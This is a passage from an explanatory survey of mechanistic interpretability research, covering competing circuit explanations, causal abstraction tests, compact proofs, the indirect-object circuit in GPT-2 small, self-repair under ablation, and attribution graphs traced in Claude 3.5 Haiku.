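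Part of the reason is that nothing in the network fixes what a neuron's activation stands for. Suppose a neuron has a high activation only when both inputs are 1. It is an AND gate if a high activation stands for 1, and a NAND gate, which gives 0 only when both inputs are 1, if a low activation stands for 1. The second reading changes how the next neuron has to be described, but the description as a whole is still correct. Some of the 45,543 explanations probably differ only in this way, which is little more than a change of notation. The differences among the 85 circuits are more serious, because they concern which parts of the network perform the computation.

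Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with algorithms that compute XOR and looking for them inside the network. They found that 159 different matches between an algorithm and the network passed the usual causal test.

Preferring the explanation with the fewest parts doesn't always settle which explanation to choose. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván examined formal definitions that circuit researchers use for whether a circuit is faithful, complete (it leaves out nothing relevant) and minimal (it includes nothing superfluous). They found that a circuit can meet all three definitions and still contain a smaller circuit that also meets them. Removing components can even make an incomplete circuit complete, so the definitions don't quite capture what people mean by these words.

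*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) has an example where preferring simplicity gives no way to choose between two explanations. They are equally small, and a symmetry of the model turns each into the other, so any preference that respects the symmetry must rank them equally.

It is hard to say how much of this applies to language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so researchers have very little evidence that could rule out an explanation. A language model accepts endless different inputs, and each gives them another chance to tell two explanations apart. But Méloux and colleagues found more explanations as their networks got larger, and they found the same problem in a network trained on images of handwritten digits. A large model has far more parts from which to build rival explanations, and nobody can list all those explanations to check how many can be ruled out.

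### Testing whether a network follows an algorithm

Méloux and colleagues used causal abstraction as their causal test. An algorithm passes if changing one of its steps always has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

Take a sentence that introduces Anna and Ben and goes on "Ben gave the book to". The right continuation is "Anna". A researcher might suggest that the network follows this algorithm:

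1. Work out whether the giver is the first or the second person named.
2. If the giver is the second, answer with the first name. If the giver is the first, answer with the second name.

To test this, the researcher replaces the part of the activations that is supposed to hold the result of step 1 with its value from a sentence in which the giver is the first person named. If the network follows the algorithm, it should now answer "Ben". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

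The hard part is deciding which part of the activations to patch. The result of step 1 may not be in any particular set of neurons, so researchers use an alignment map, φ, which converts the activations h into a new set of numbers and reserves some of them for the result. The swap then works like this:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h), with the reserved numbers replaced)

Researchers train φ to make the network and the algorithm agree as often as possible. They usually allow only linear maps, such as rotations, on the hypothesis that networks store information in linear directions. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be linear.

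Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, worked out what happens if φ can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task will then match any network, provided that:

- the possible inputs form a countable list, as texts do
- no two inputs produce identical activations at any layer
- at every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output
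- the algorithm's steps can fit into the network's layers in the right order
- the network solves the task.

This is roughly because a powerful enough map can carry out the algorithm itself. If every input produces a unique pattern of activations, the map can identify the input from that pattern, compute whatever the algorithm would compute, and choose new activations that make the network give the required answer. This produces a perfect score even though the algorithm is in the map.

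The last two conditions are usually met, since researchers seldom try to explain how a network does something it can't do. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the second and third can fail, but give reasons to think both hold approximately for real models.

The theorem shows only that such maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether they could find them by training. They used the Pythia language models and sentences like the one about Anna and Ben. Only the two larger models they tested, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, had learned to complete such sentences. With a nonlinear map, the algorithm matched perfectly even in models with random weights, which can't complete any sentence sensibly. In another experiment, they studied a small MLP that compared pairs of values. With linear maps, the relevant information seemed easier to find in the earlier layers, but this pattern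 vanished with nonlinear maps. A researcher trying to learn where the network compared the values would therefore have reached a different answer depending on the type of map.

Two further results show that the maps can't match everything in practice. One algorithm for comparing the pairs never got much above 50% accuracy, probably because the map was too small. Accuracy was also low when Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with others. The map had apparently memorised names rather than learned anything general about how the network treats givers and receivers. This is good evidence that testing explanations on new cases can catch at least some false ones.

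Returning to linear maps would solve much of the problem if networks store information linearly. In the Pythia experiments, linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to take this as support for the linear hypothesis, but said they couldn't justify the inference formally. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that researchers have found nonlinear representations in small recurrent networks, but reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly.

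Linear maps can mislead researchers too. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some link unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for, creating causal pathways that the network doesn't use. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Maps that can only rotate the activations were less prone to this, but they failed to recover meaningful representations in tasks that needed a more flexible map.

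*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under corresponding interventions may not show where in the network each variable is. To locate the variables, a researcher also has to divide the network into blocks and assign each variable to one of them. The same network and algorithm can have more than one valid alignment, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also notes.

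An explanation of coherence therefore needs more than an algorithm that matches the model. Someone might propose that a model writing a detective story stores the culprit in a variable and uses it in every chapter. With a flexible enough map, they could probably get this algorithm to match the model. The match would be persuasive if a simple map, trained on some stories, also worked on stories with different plots and suspects.

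### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict what a network will do and change its behaviour as they intend. Researchers who insist on uniqueness will need stricter criteria, perhaps requiring an explanation to fit several kinds of evidence at once.

Like pluralism, this reply helps less when two explanations answer the same question, because they may give the same predictions for every conversation tested so far and different predictions for the next one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also considers the realist view that a network implements one particular algorithm. Realists can't set aside the problem of uniqueness, because they need evidence that singles out that algorithm.

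*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* contains no theorems, but it proposes a way to gather such evidence. Its principles come largely from neuroscience, where researchers have faced the same difficulties for decades. One difficulty is that an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does. When neuroscientists suddenly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing is disrupted, but when they destroy the region permanently, the bird recovers. The sudden silencing also upsets circuits downstream, so the disrupted song is poor evidence of what the region itself does.

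Another principle is the philosophers' point that a mechanism includes the organisation of its parts, and the paper shows how experiments can reveal that organisation. Its example comes from mice that had to wait before making a movement. While a mouse waits, a motor area in each half of its brain maintains a pattern of activity that predicts the movement. The two halves might work independently, back each other up, or each need the other to maintain the pattern. When the experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both, the pattern didn't recover before the wait ended. So either half could maintain the pattern and use it to restore the other.

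Neither experiment would have shown this by itself. The same approach could distinguish between explanations of a language model that predict the same result for every ablation of a single component but different results for some combination. But GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million groups of three, so researchers would need a theory to choose which combinations to test.

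The paper also recommends looking for what stays the same when the details change. In some studies, a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model sizes, even though different components carried it out. Sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same activations can find different individual features within the same wider subspaces.

This is probably the best response to the 85 circuits. If every explanation that fits a network shares some organisation, researchers can be confident about that organisation without choosing between the explanations. However, the studies behind this principle are about circuits and features, and whole responses might not have a stable organisation of this kind.

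### Short proofs and unexplained noise

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubted that a short explanation could capture what a network does. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a way to measure how much an explanation shortens a network's description. They used explanations to prove that a network's accuracy can't fall below a certain level, then compared the length of each proof with the accuracy it guaranteed.

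Gross and colleagues trained 151 very simple transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. Each network read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and had to output the largest. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time. The researchers could explain quite well how they worked. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention. The head then copies the number it attends to into the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

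One could prove how accurate such a network is by running it on all 16,777,216 possible inputs. This gives the exact answer and requires no understanding of how the network works, but it takes a huge amount of computation even for this network. For a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible thousand-token texts has about 4,700 digits.

A shorter proof uses the explanation to avoid checking most of the inputs. For example, Gross and colleagues proved that if a network is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers in them, it must also be right on the more varied sequences that combine them, so they only had to check the simple ones. Wherever the explanation left something out, the proof had to assume that the unexplained part took whatever values would most harm the network's accuracy.

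| Type of proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simple sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation to avoid checking even those | 2 million | 70.2% |

Gross and colleagues cut the computation their proof required by a factor of about four million while lowering the accuracy it guaranteed by less than five percentage points. Cutting the computation by another factor of sixteen lowered the guarantee by 25 more points. Further simplifications brought the guarantee below 30%, and some brought it nearly to zero, although the networks' actual accuracy did not change.

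Better understanding of the network improved this trade-off. When Gross and colleagues used the fact that some quantities in the network barely varied, the guarantee rose from 35% to 70% with a proof of about the same length. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was also higher for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. A proof can therefore test an explanation, and more strictly than most tests do, because it covers every input. But the proofs gave Gross and colleagues no major new insight into how the networks worked. A proof also needs a formal definition of success, which exists for finding the largest of four numbers but not for writing a coherent paragraph.

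The most important obstacle Gross and colleagues met was what they call structureless noise. The table of numbers that determines which tokens the attention head attends to is almost entirely one simple pattern, about 620 times stronger than the next strongest. They could replace the whole table with that pattern and introduce only a small error. But the network computes the table by multiplying four smaller tables together. Simplifying each of the four separately introduced four small errors, and because they couldn't explain how these errors combined, the proof had to assume the worst case. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

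This is a small, exact version of the puzzle about coordination. The parts of the network were imperfect, but they worked together without making each other's errors worse. Gross and colleagues could confirm this by multiplying the tables, but they couldn't explain why it happened except by doing that multiplication. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation, understandable to people, of why errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, this would be a principled limit on explaining coherence, since the only full account of why the parts don't make each other's errors worse would be the arithmetic itself. But this is speculation drawn from very small networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites later work on compact proofs by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues, so work on the approach has continued beyond its first toy problem.

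Gross and colleagues suggest arguing about the typical case instead of guaranteeing the worst case. If a hundred errors of size 1 all point the same way, they add up to 100. If each is equally likely to be positive or negative, they mostly cancel, and the total is usually around 10. Showing that a network's errors cancel in this way would give a short explanation of why their total stays small, though it could still be large on rare inputs.

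## Experiments on circuits for single tasks

The networks that Gross and colleagues explained could do only one thing. A language model uses the same components for thousands of tasks, so researchers usually pick one task and look for the components that matter to it. This has produced the most detailed explanations so far of how parts of a language model work. But researchers can find out which parts matter without learning how they work together, as a well-known experiment on a computer chip shows.

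### Testing the methods on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied popular methods from neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I. Engineers understand this chip completely. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (by adding two numbers, for instance) and moves on to the next. The part that adds is made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. If the methods worked, they should have recovered something like this description.

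Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors, which made an exact simulation possible. Jonas and Kording could therefore record every transistor and wire while the simulated chip started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the games still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered to some games and not to others, because each transistor does a small job inside something like an adder, and only some of the games depended on that job. A careless researcher could have misread this result as evidence that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong.

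Other methods were misleading in different ways. The activity of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although Jonas and Kording knew that these transistors had no direct role in setting it. Most pairs of transistors were almost uncorrelated, which wrongly suggested that they worked independently. A model that assumed independence failed badly at predicting the activity of larger groups. So a system can be highly organised even if pairs of its parts show hardly any of that organisation.

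Some of the results were correct. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, two of them matched the chip's clock signals and a third tracked its switching between reading and writing memory. But even with a perfect wiring diagram, they never recovered the chip's organisation, meaning the cycle of reading, decoding and executing instructions, and the levels that lead from transistors to gates to adders.

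Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* collected neuroscientists' reactions to a comparison between a computer chip and the brain. Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading", pointing out that brains have backup circuits and, unlike chips, don't separate software from hardware. Anthony Zador was more sympathetic and thought it unclear whether current methods would ever show how the brain computes. Language models resemble brains in both respects Sejnowski mentioned, since they have backup circuits and their abilities are in their weights. But researchers can read everything in a language model and repeat any experiment exactly, as they can with a chip.

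Jonas and Kording thought disabling transistors gave poor results because starting a game involves many of the chip's functions at once. They believed the experiment would have been more informative if they had been able to make the chip repeat a single mathematical operation. Circuit researchers do something similar when they choose a very narrow task.

Removing parts one at a time may also be to blame. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, used simulated evolution to produce a tiny network that played Space Invaders. It played poorly, averaging 337 points, against 148 for random play and 1,652 for people. Removing neuron 0 had almost no effect on the score, but removing only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than removing any other single part. The network apparently played worse when neuron 0 lacked this connection than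 when the whole neuron was gone.

Fakhar and Hilgetag then removed parts in many combinations and calculated each part's Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a reward among people who earned it together. Here it is the average difference a part makes to the score when it joins a group of other parts, taken over many groups. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important neuron in the network. They also found pairs of parts where removing one undid the damage from removing the other.

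Removing combinations of parts reveals cooperation, but a Shapley value is a single number for each part. Neuron 0's value measures how much of the score to credit to it. To find out why it deserves that credit, Fakhar and Hilgetag had to study the connections. The most important ones were those through which two neurons inhibited themselves and each other.

### Twenty-six heads for one kind of sentence

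Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described the best-known circuit in a language model in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object.

A model gives every token a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues subtracted the wrong name's logit from the right name's. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

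Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, first finding the heads that directly affected the two names' logits, then the heads that affected those heads, and so on. At each stage they used path patching, which replaces one head's contribution to a particular destination without changing its other effects. They took the replacement from a sentence of the same form with three unrelated names, so that the sentence had no single right answer.

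In the order in which the network runs, the circuit works like this:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads provide the same information by another route. Previous token heads have already recorded, at the word "went", that the token before it was "John", and the induction heads use this to find the place.
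2. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (the S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and copy this information across. It then becomes part of the queries of the name mover heads.
3. Three name mover heads, also at "to", attend to names earlier in the sentence. Because of the altered queries they pay less attention to "John", so most of their attention goes to "Mary". They copy that name to the output.

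Two more heads, the negative name movers, lower the score of whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this stops the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

This explains how the parts cooperate as well as what each one does. Step 1 mainly passes a position to step 2, in this case that the repeated name first appeared as the fourth word. Wang and colleagues tested this by patching the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads. Changing only the position lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did, while changing only the names lowered it less than 8% as much. The early heads supply a pointer that works for any name, and the later heads use it to direct their attention. This is a small example of what Kelly wanted from a composition principle.

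The explanation also helps predict when the model will fail. If the model avoids the name that has appeared twice, then repeating "Mary" too should confuse it. Wang and colleagues inserted an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names appeared twice before the missing word. The model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what the heads do with them.

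### What the 87% leaves out

Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness by knocking out every attention head outside the circuit. The remaining 26 heads produced 87% of the full model's logit difference.

That is impressive for so few heads, but the rest of the network still contributed. Wang and colleagues knocked out a head by replacing its output with its average over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. This removes what depends on the particular names and keeps whatever is the same in every such sentence, including most of the grammar. They also left all the MLP layers running. The model could still do the task after losing almost any one of these layers, but not when they removed every MLP layer after the first.

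The logit difference only compares "Mary" with "John". On average the model gave the right name a probability of 49%, with the rest going to other words. The circuit explains why "Mary" is more likely than "John", but not why the model predicts a name here when "the" or "his" would also be grammatical. So the experiment mostly kept fixed the part of coordination that the leaf example was about, where grammar and subject matter have to produce one word together.

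Wang and colleagues also checked whether the circuit was complete. Removing the same heads from a complete circuit and from the full model should affect both about equally. This held when they removed heads at random or a whole class at a time. But when they searched for the sets of heads whose removal would make the two differ most, they found some that left the logit differences up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes and usually made no obvious sense. Parts of the model must therefore work together in ways that the three steps don't describe.

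A smaller circuit, without the negative name movers and the backup heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the larger circuit was off by 0.46. But the smaller circuit failed even the easier tests of completeness. A circuit can therefore score high on faithfulness and still leave out part of the explanation.

Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to study GPT-2 small's mistakes, because the answer is a single word and there is an existing circuit to compare with. These practical advantages also explain why so much of the best evidence comes from a kind of sentence that people rarely need a language model to complete.

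### When the rest of the network compensates

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers together, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, as other heads copied "Mary" to the output instead. They called the eight strongest of these heads "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers. The others were more varied, and one seemed to keep track of the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup behavior came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it can't rely too heavily on any of them.

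In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of compensation in a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters trained without dropout, which showed that dropout isn't necessary for it. Their prompts were 1,209 unfinished statements of fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

Researchers measured the importance of each layer in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that score falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output for other prompts and the later layers run on the changed input. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because damage can spread to later layers.

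The later layers were making up for the loss. In the examples McGrath and colleagues examined closely, one later attention layer contributed more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. When the missing layer was near the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score.

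An important component may therefore look unimportant when ablated, and the circuit a researcher finds after an ablation may not be the one the model normally uses. McGrath and colleagues also thought it strange that a model would have this ability, because nobody removes layers in ordinary use and a mechanism for replacing them seems like a waste of parameters.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found at least two causes of self-repair. One is that the network rescales the residual stream before producing its output, so removing one contribution can increase the effect of the rest. Another is that a few late MLP neurons counteract an earlier head, and do so less when that head is removed. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and probably has no single explanation.

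Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the parts that seem to repair a network after an ablation were already opposing the removed part, and that ablation releases this opposition. If so, nothing new switches on when a part is removed.

They tested this on four open models that had to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect. Ahmad and colleagues adjusted these neurons by degrees. A setting of λ = 1 left the usual activation, λ = 0 put it halfway between its values for the true and false versions of the statement, and λ = −1 gave it the value for the opposite version. They then measured how much each later part of the network contributed to the right verdict. The contributions roughly followed a straight line:

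contribution = own + γλ

"Own" is the part's contribution that doesn't depend on the adjusted neurons, and γ is how strongly the part responds to them. If γ is negative, the part is a counterweight, which helps the right answer more as the main signal weakens. A backup that switched on only after damage would give a flat line with a bend.

Of the 81 later parts they tested, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three settings also predicted the results at settings in between fairly well. In GPT-2 small, the intervention could reach ten heads of Wang and colleagues' circuit. Seven of these followed the same law, all as counterweights.

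If Ahmad and colleagues are right, self-repair reveals a measurable relationship between parts of the undamaged model. They could even estimate the size of γ, though only roughly, by comparing what the main neurons write to the residual stream with what the later part reads from it. This relationship explains cooperation better than a list of backups does. But Ahmad and colleagues studied only one-word verdicts, and they chose parts whose weights already had a clear link to words about truth and falsity. They leave open whether the law holds when a model writes longer text.

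Models may also compensate for removed heads through more than one process. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. As more heads were removed, backup heads contributed more and the heads that suppress copying became much less active. A second experiment left the retrieval heads in place and cut only their direct connections to certain later heads. The suppressing heads still became less active, but the backup heads didn't contribute more. Backup therefore seems to depend on indirect routes through the network, and the release of existing opposition may explain only part of the compensation. Such opposition could be very common, as *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that layers tend to reduce the effects of the layers just before them.

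*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does at least offer a better way to find backups. It ranked GPT-2 small's heads by how much removing each one mattered, and the eight known backups ranked only slightly above chance. When the three name movers were removed first, the same heads ranked near the top. The ranking's score for identifying the backups rose from 0.60 to 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. As with neuron 0 in the Space Invaders network, removing one part at a time had hidden what these heads could do.

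### Different ways of removing a part

Faithfulness also depends on whether researchers replace the parts they remove with zeros, an average, or the activations from another prompt. Wang and colleagues avoided zeros because the results were noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the usual average. Ahmad and colleagues cite several studies in which this choice changed which components seemed to matter and how faithful a circuit appeared.

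Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 when a statement is true and 1 when it is false. Setting it to 2 removes the information about which is the case. Setting it to zero produces a stronger signal for "false" than any false statement would. If the statement is true, this reverses the original signal, and λ in Ahmad and colleagues' formula is −2. If the statement is false, it exaggerates the correct signal, and λ is 2. An experimenter who sets the neuron to zero for every prompt is therefore running different experiments on different prompts.

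So the 87% depends on the 26 heads, the method of knocking out the other heads, and the choice to compare two names. This adds to the problem that several circuits can fit the same network, since even a single circuit's score can change with the experimenter's choices. A claim that a set of parts is enough to produce coherent text may likewise depend on what the other parts were doing during the test.

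### The same heads in different tasks

If every task needed its own circuit, a catalogue of circuits would explain little about the model as a whole. In 2023 Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick found some evidence that different tasks share parts of their circuits. They showed that a larger version of GPT-2 had a similar circuit for the Mary and John sentences, then compared it with the circuit for a seemingly unrelated task, in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and has to give the colour of one of them. About 78% of the heads in the two circuits were the same.

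The model was much worse at the colour task, getting only 49.6% of the answers right. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads in the middle layers so that the colour circuit behaved more like the name circuit, accuracy rose to 93.7%. They used an explanation of how the parts work together in one task to repair how they work together in another, which tests the explanation much harder than labelling the heads does.

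A reused head may also play different roles in different tasks. Induction heads are known for making a repeated word more likely, but in Wang and colleagues' circuit they help to locate a name that the model should avoid. Wang and colleagues had not worked out how the heads do this. If a part's role depends on what other parts are doing, a description of it has to include them.

### Answers without a single procedure

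Arithmetic seems to be messier than the name circuit, which has a tidy algorithm. In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues examined how language models solve short sums and found that MLP neurons did much of the computation, each following a crude rule. One neuron might respond when one of the numbers was in a certain range, and another to a pattern in the expected answer. Each neuron raised the scores of the answers that fitted its rule. Nikankin and colleagues called the result a bag of heuristics and found that it accounted for most of the models' accuracy. They found no sign of the column-by-column method that children learn.

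Suppose the sum is 47 + 38. One rule raises the scores of answers from 80 to 89, and another raises the scores of answers that end in 5. Neither rule can solve the sum alone, but the network adds their contributions, and 85 is the only answer that benefits from both. This works as long as the rules are right often enough and make different mistakes. The neurons don't need to exchange information, and no separate part has to combine their results.

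This is a simple explanation of how a large number of parts can produce one answer. It also shows that a sensible answer is weak evidence that a single procedure produced it. It doesn't explain why training produced rules that fit together so well. Researchers can list and check the rules for one kind of sum, but not for everything a model writes. If most of a model's abilities work like this, the full list would be extremely long.

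In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) discuss what such findings mean for the claim that language models understand things. They distinguish three levels of understanding and argue that language models show signs of all of them. At the first level, a model has a concept, for example through a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responds to descriptions in many languages. At the second, it connects concepts into facts. At the highest, it no longer relies on memorised facts and instead uses a circuit that captures the principle behind them.

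But Beckmann and Queloz also think this understanding is very unlike ours, because a model may use several mechanisms side by side for the same problem, which they call parallel mechanisms. A person who has learned a general rule for adding numbers can usually forget the special cases, whereas a model may keep both and add up the results.

Even in the name circuit, the duplicate token heads and the induction heads find the first "John" in different ways. The experiments give us no reason to assume that one answer comes from one line of thought, so an explanation of coherence should cover how separate mechanisms come to produce the same answer, and what happens when they don't.

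### Training a network to have simple circuits

These researchers all tried to interpret models that had already been trained. Another approach is to train a model to be easier to interpret from the start. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published in November 2025, a few weeks before Gao's defence of ambitious interpretability. They trained small transformers on computer code and forced nearly all of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed as much of the network as they could without harming its performance.

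One task was to close quoted text in Python code, where the opening and closing quotation marks can be single or double but must match. In the full circuit, an early MLP layer produces one signal that a quotation mark is present and another for its type. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, and the model then predicts the matching mark.

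On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than the ones Gao and colleagues got by pruning ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Because most of the weights are zero, each part of the model also has far fewer routes by which it could disturb another. Researchers can see most of what a neuron affects by looking at its few connections. In an ordinary model, they would have to show that thousands of small effects cancel out, which is where Gross and colleagues got stuck.

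At a given size, a model with more zero weights is easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues estimated that their sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. They also had trouble keeping the circuits interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights. GPT-2 small, already an old and very limited model, has about 124 million weights.

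It isn't clear whether anyone has made much more progress since. Barez and colleagues list weight-sparse training among five approaches to making networks interpretable by design, so it has at least become a recognised line of research. Gao and colleagues also tried linking a sparse model to an ordinary one, hoping to use the first to explain the second, but their results were preliminary. Without such a link, a sparse model can show that a network is able to close quotation marks in a simple way, but the models people use may do it quite differently.

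## Tracing whole responses in large models

Gao and colleagues made networks easier to read by training them differently. In March 2025, a team at Anthropic published a way to study an existing network by building a more readable stand-in for part of it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. The second paper's cases include a line of verse that the model planned and a refusal that came late, so they concern continuity as well as coordination.

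### How to build an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a map of the steps that led from a prompt to one token of the output. Ameisen and colleagues build it like this:

1. They train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP layers. At each layer it reads the residual stream and turns it into a long list of features, nearly all of them inactive. A feature can contribute to the imitated output of its own layer's MLP and of every later one.
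2. They run the model on a prompt, record where each attention head attends, and hold those attention patterns fixed.
3. They replace the MLP layers with the transcoder. Wherever its output differs from the real one, they add the difference back as an "error node", which nobody can interpret.
4. They calculate how much each active feature adds to every later feature and to the output.
5. They prune the nodes and connections that matter least to the output.
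6. They group the remaining features by hand when several have related meanings and do the same job.
7. They inhibit or activate some of these groups in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

Attention and the rescaling of the residual stream are fixed, so everything between one feature and the next is just multiplication and addition. For a source feature s and a later feature t:

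effect of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The total input to t is the sum of all these effects, including those from the prompt's tokens and the error nodes, and t activates if that sum passes a threshold.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Haiku's transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token. Pruning usually removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%, but it can still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so the researchers group features. For example, when a model had to abbreviate the name of a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to "Digital" in slightly different ways. Ameisen and colleagues treated them as one because only the word's first letter mattered for this task.

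The stand-in reproduces the model's output exactly only because the error nodes add back everything it gets wrong. Without them, the best transcoder for a small 18-layer model matched the model's next token on 50% of the test prompts, which excluded prompts that the model got wrong or that were very easy for it. A graph is therefore a hypothesis about the real model, and the interventions in step 7 test it.

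### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then found the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences.

The graph contained both a path from Dallas to Austin through Texas and direct connections that bypassed Texas. Along the path through Texas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated features that make the model more likely to name some capital city. The Texas features and the name-a-capital features then jointly activated features that promote "Austin".

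Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by pushing the activations of each group of features below zero in the real model. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the name-a-capital features, and the model then named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the name-a-capital features and had little effect on the Texas features. When the researchers inhibited the name-a-capital features, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

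The researchers also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features that represented California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model output "Sacramento". Memorised links between Dallas and Austin could not have produced that answer, so the two-step route must have contributed to it.

This explains coordination very well. It predicted the result in a case that nobody had used to construct it, and it shows why the parts fit together. One group of features narrows the answer to Texas, another narrows it to capitals, and both support Austin. Still, some details are unexplained. One late feature lowered the score of "Austin" just when the model was about to write it, much as the negative name movers do in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Lindsey and colleagues often saw such features and suspect that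 they regulate confidence, but don't know why they are so common.

The interventions are also weaker evidence than they look. Lindsey and colleagues hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects before that layer agree with the graph. They therefore rely mainly on changes in what the model writes.

### Meaning, language and one word

Lindsey and colleagues tested a case closer to the leaf example, where one word reflects both grammar and subject matter. They asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. To answer, the model has to combine an operation (finding an opposite), the word to apply it to, and a language.

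The researchers could change the operation, the word it applied to, and the language separately. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, it gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. Replacing the features that track the language changed only the language of the answer. So a large part of this coordination is fairly tidy, with separate groups of features determining separate aspects of the word.

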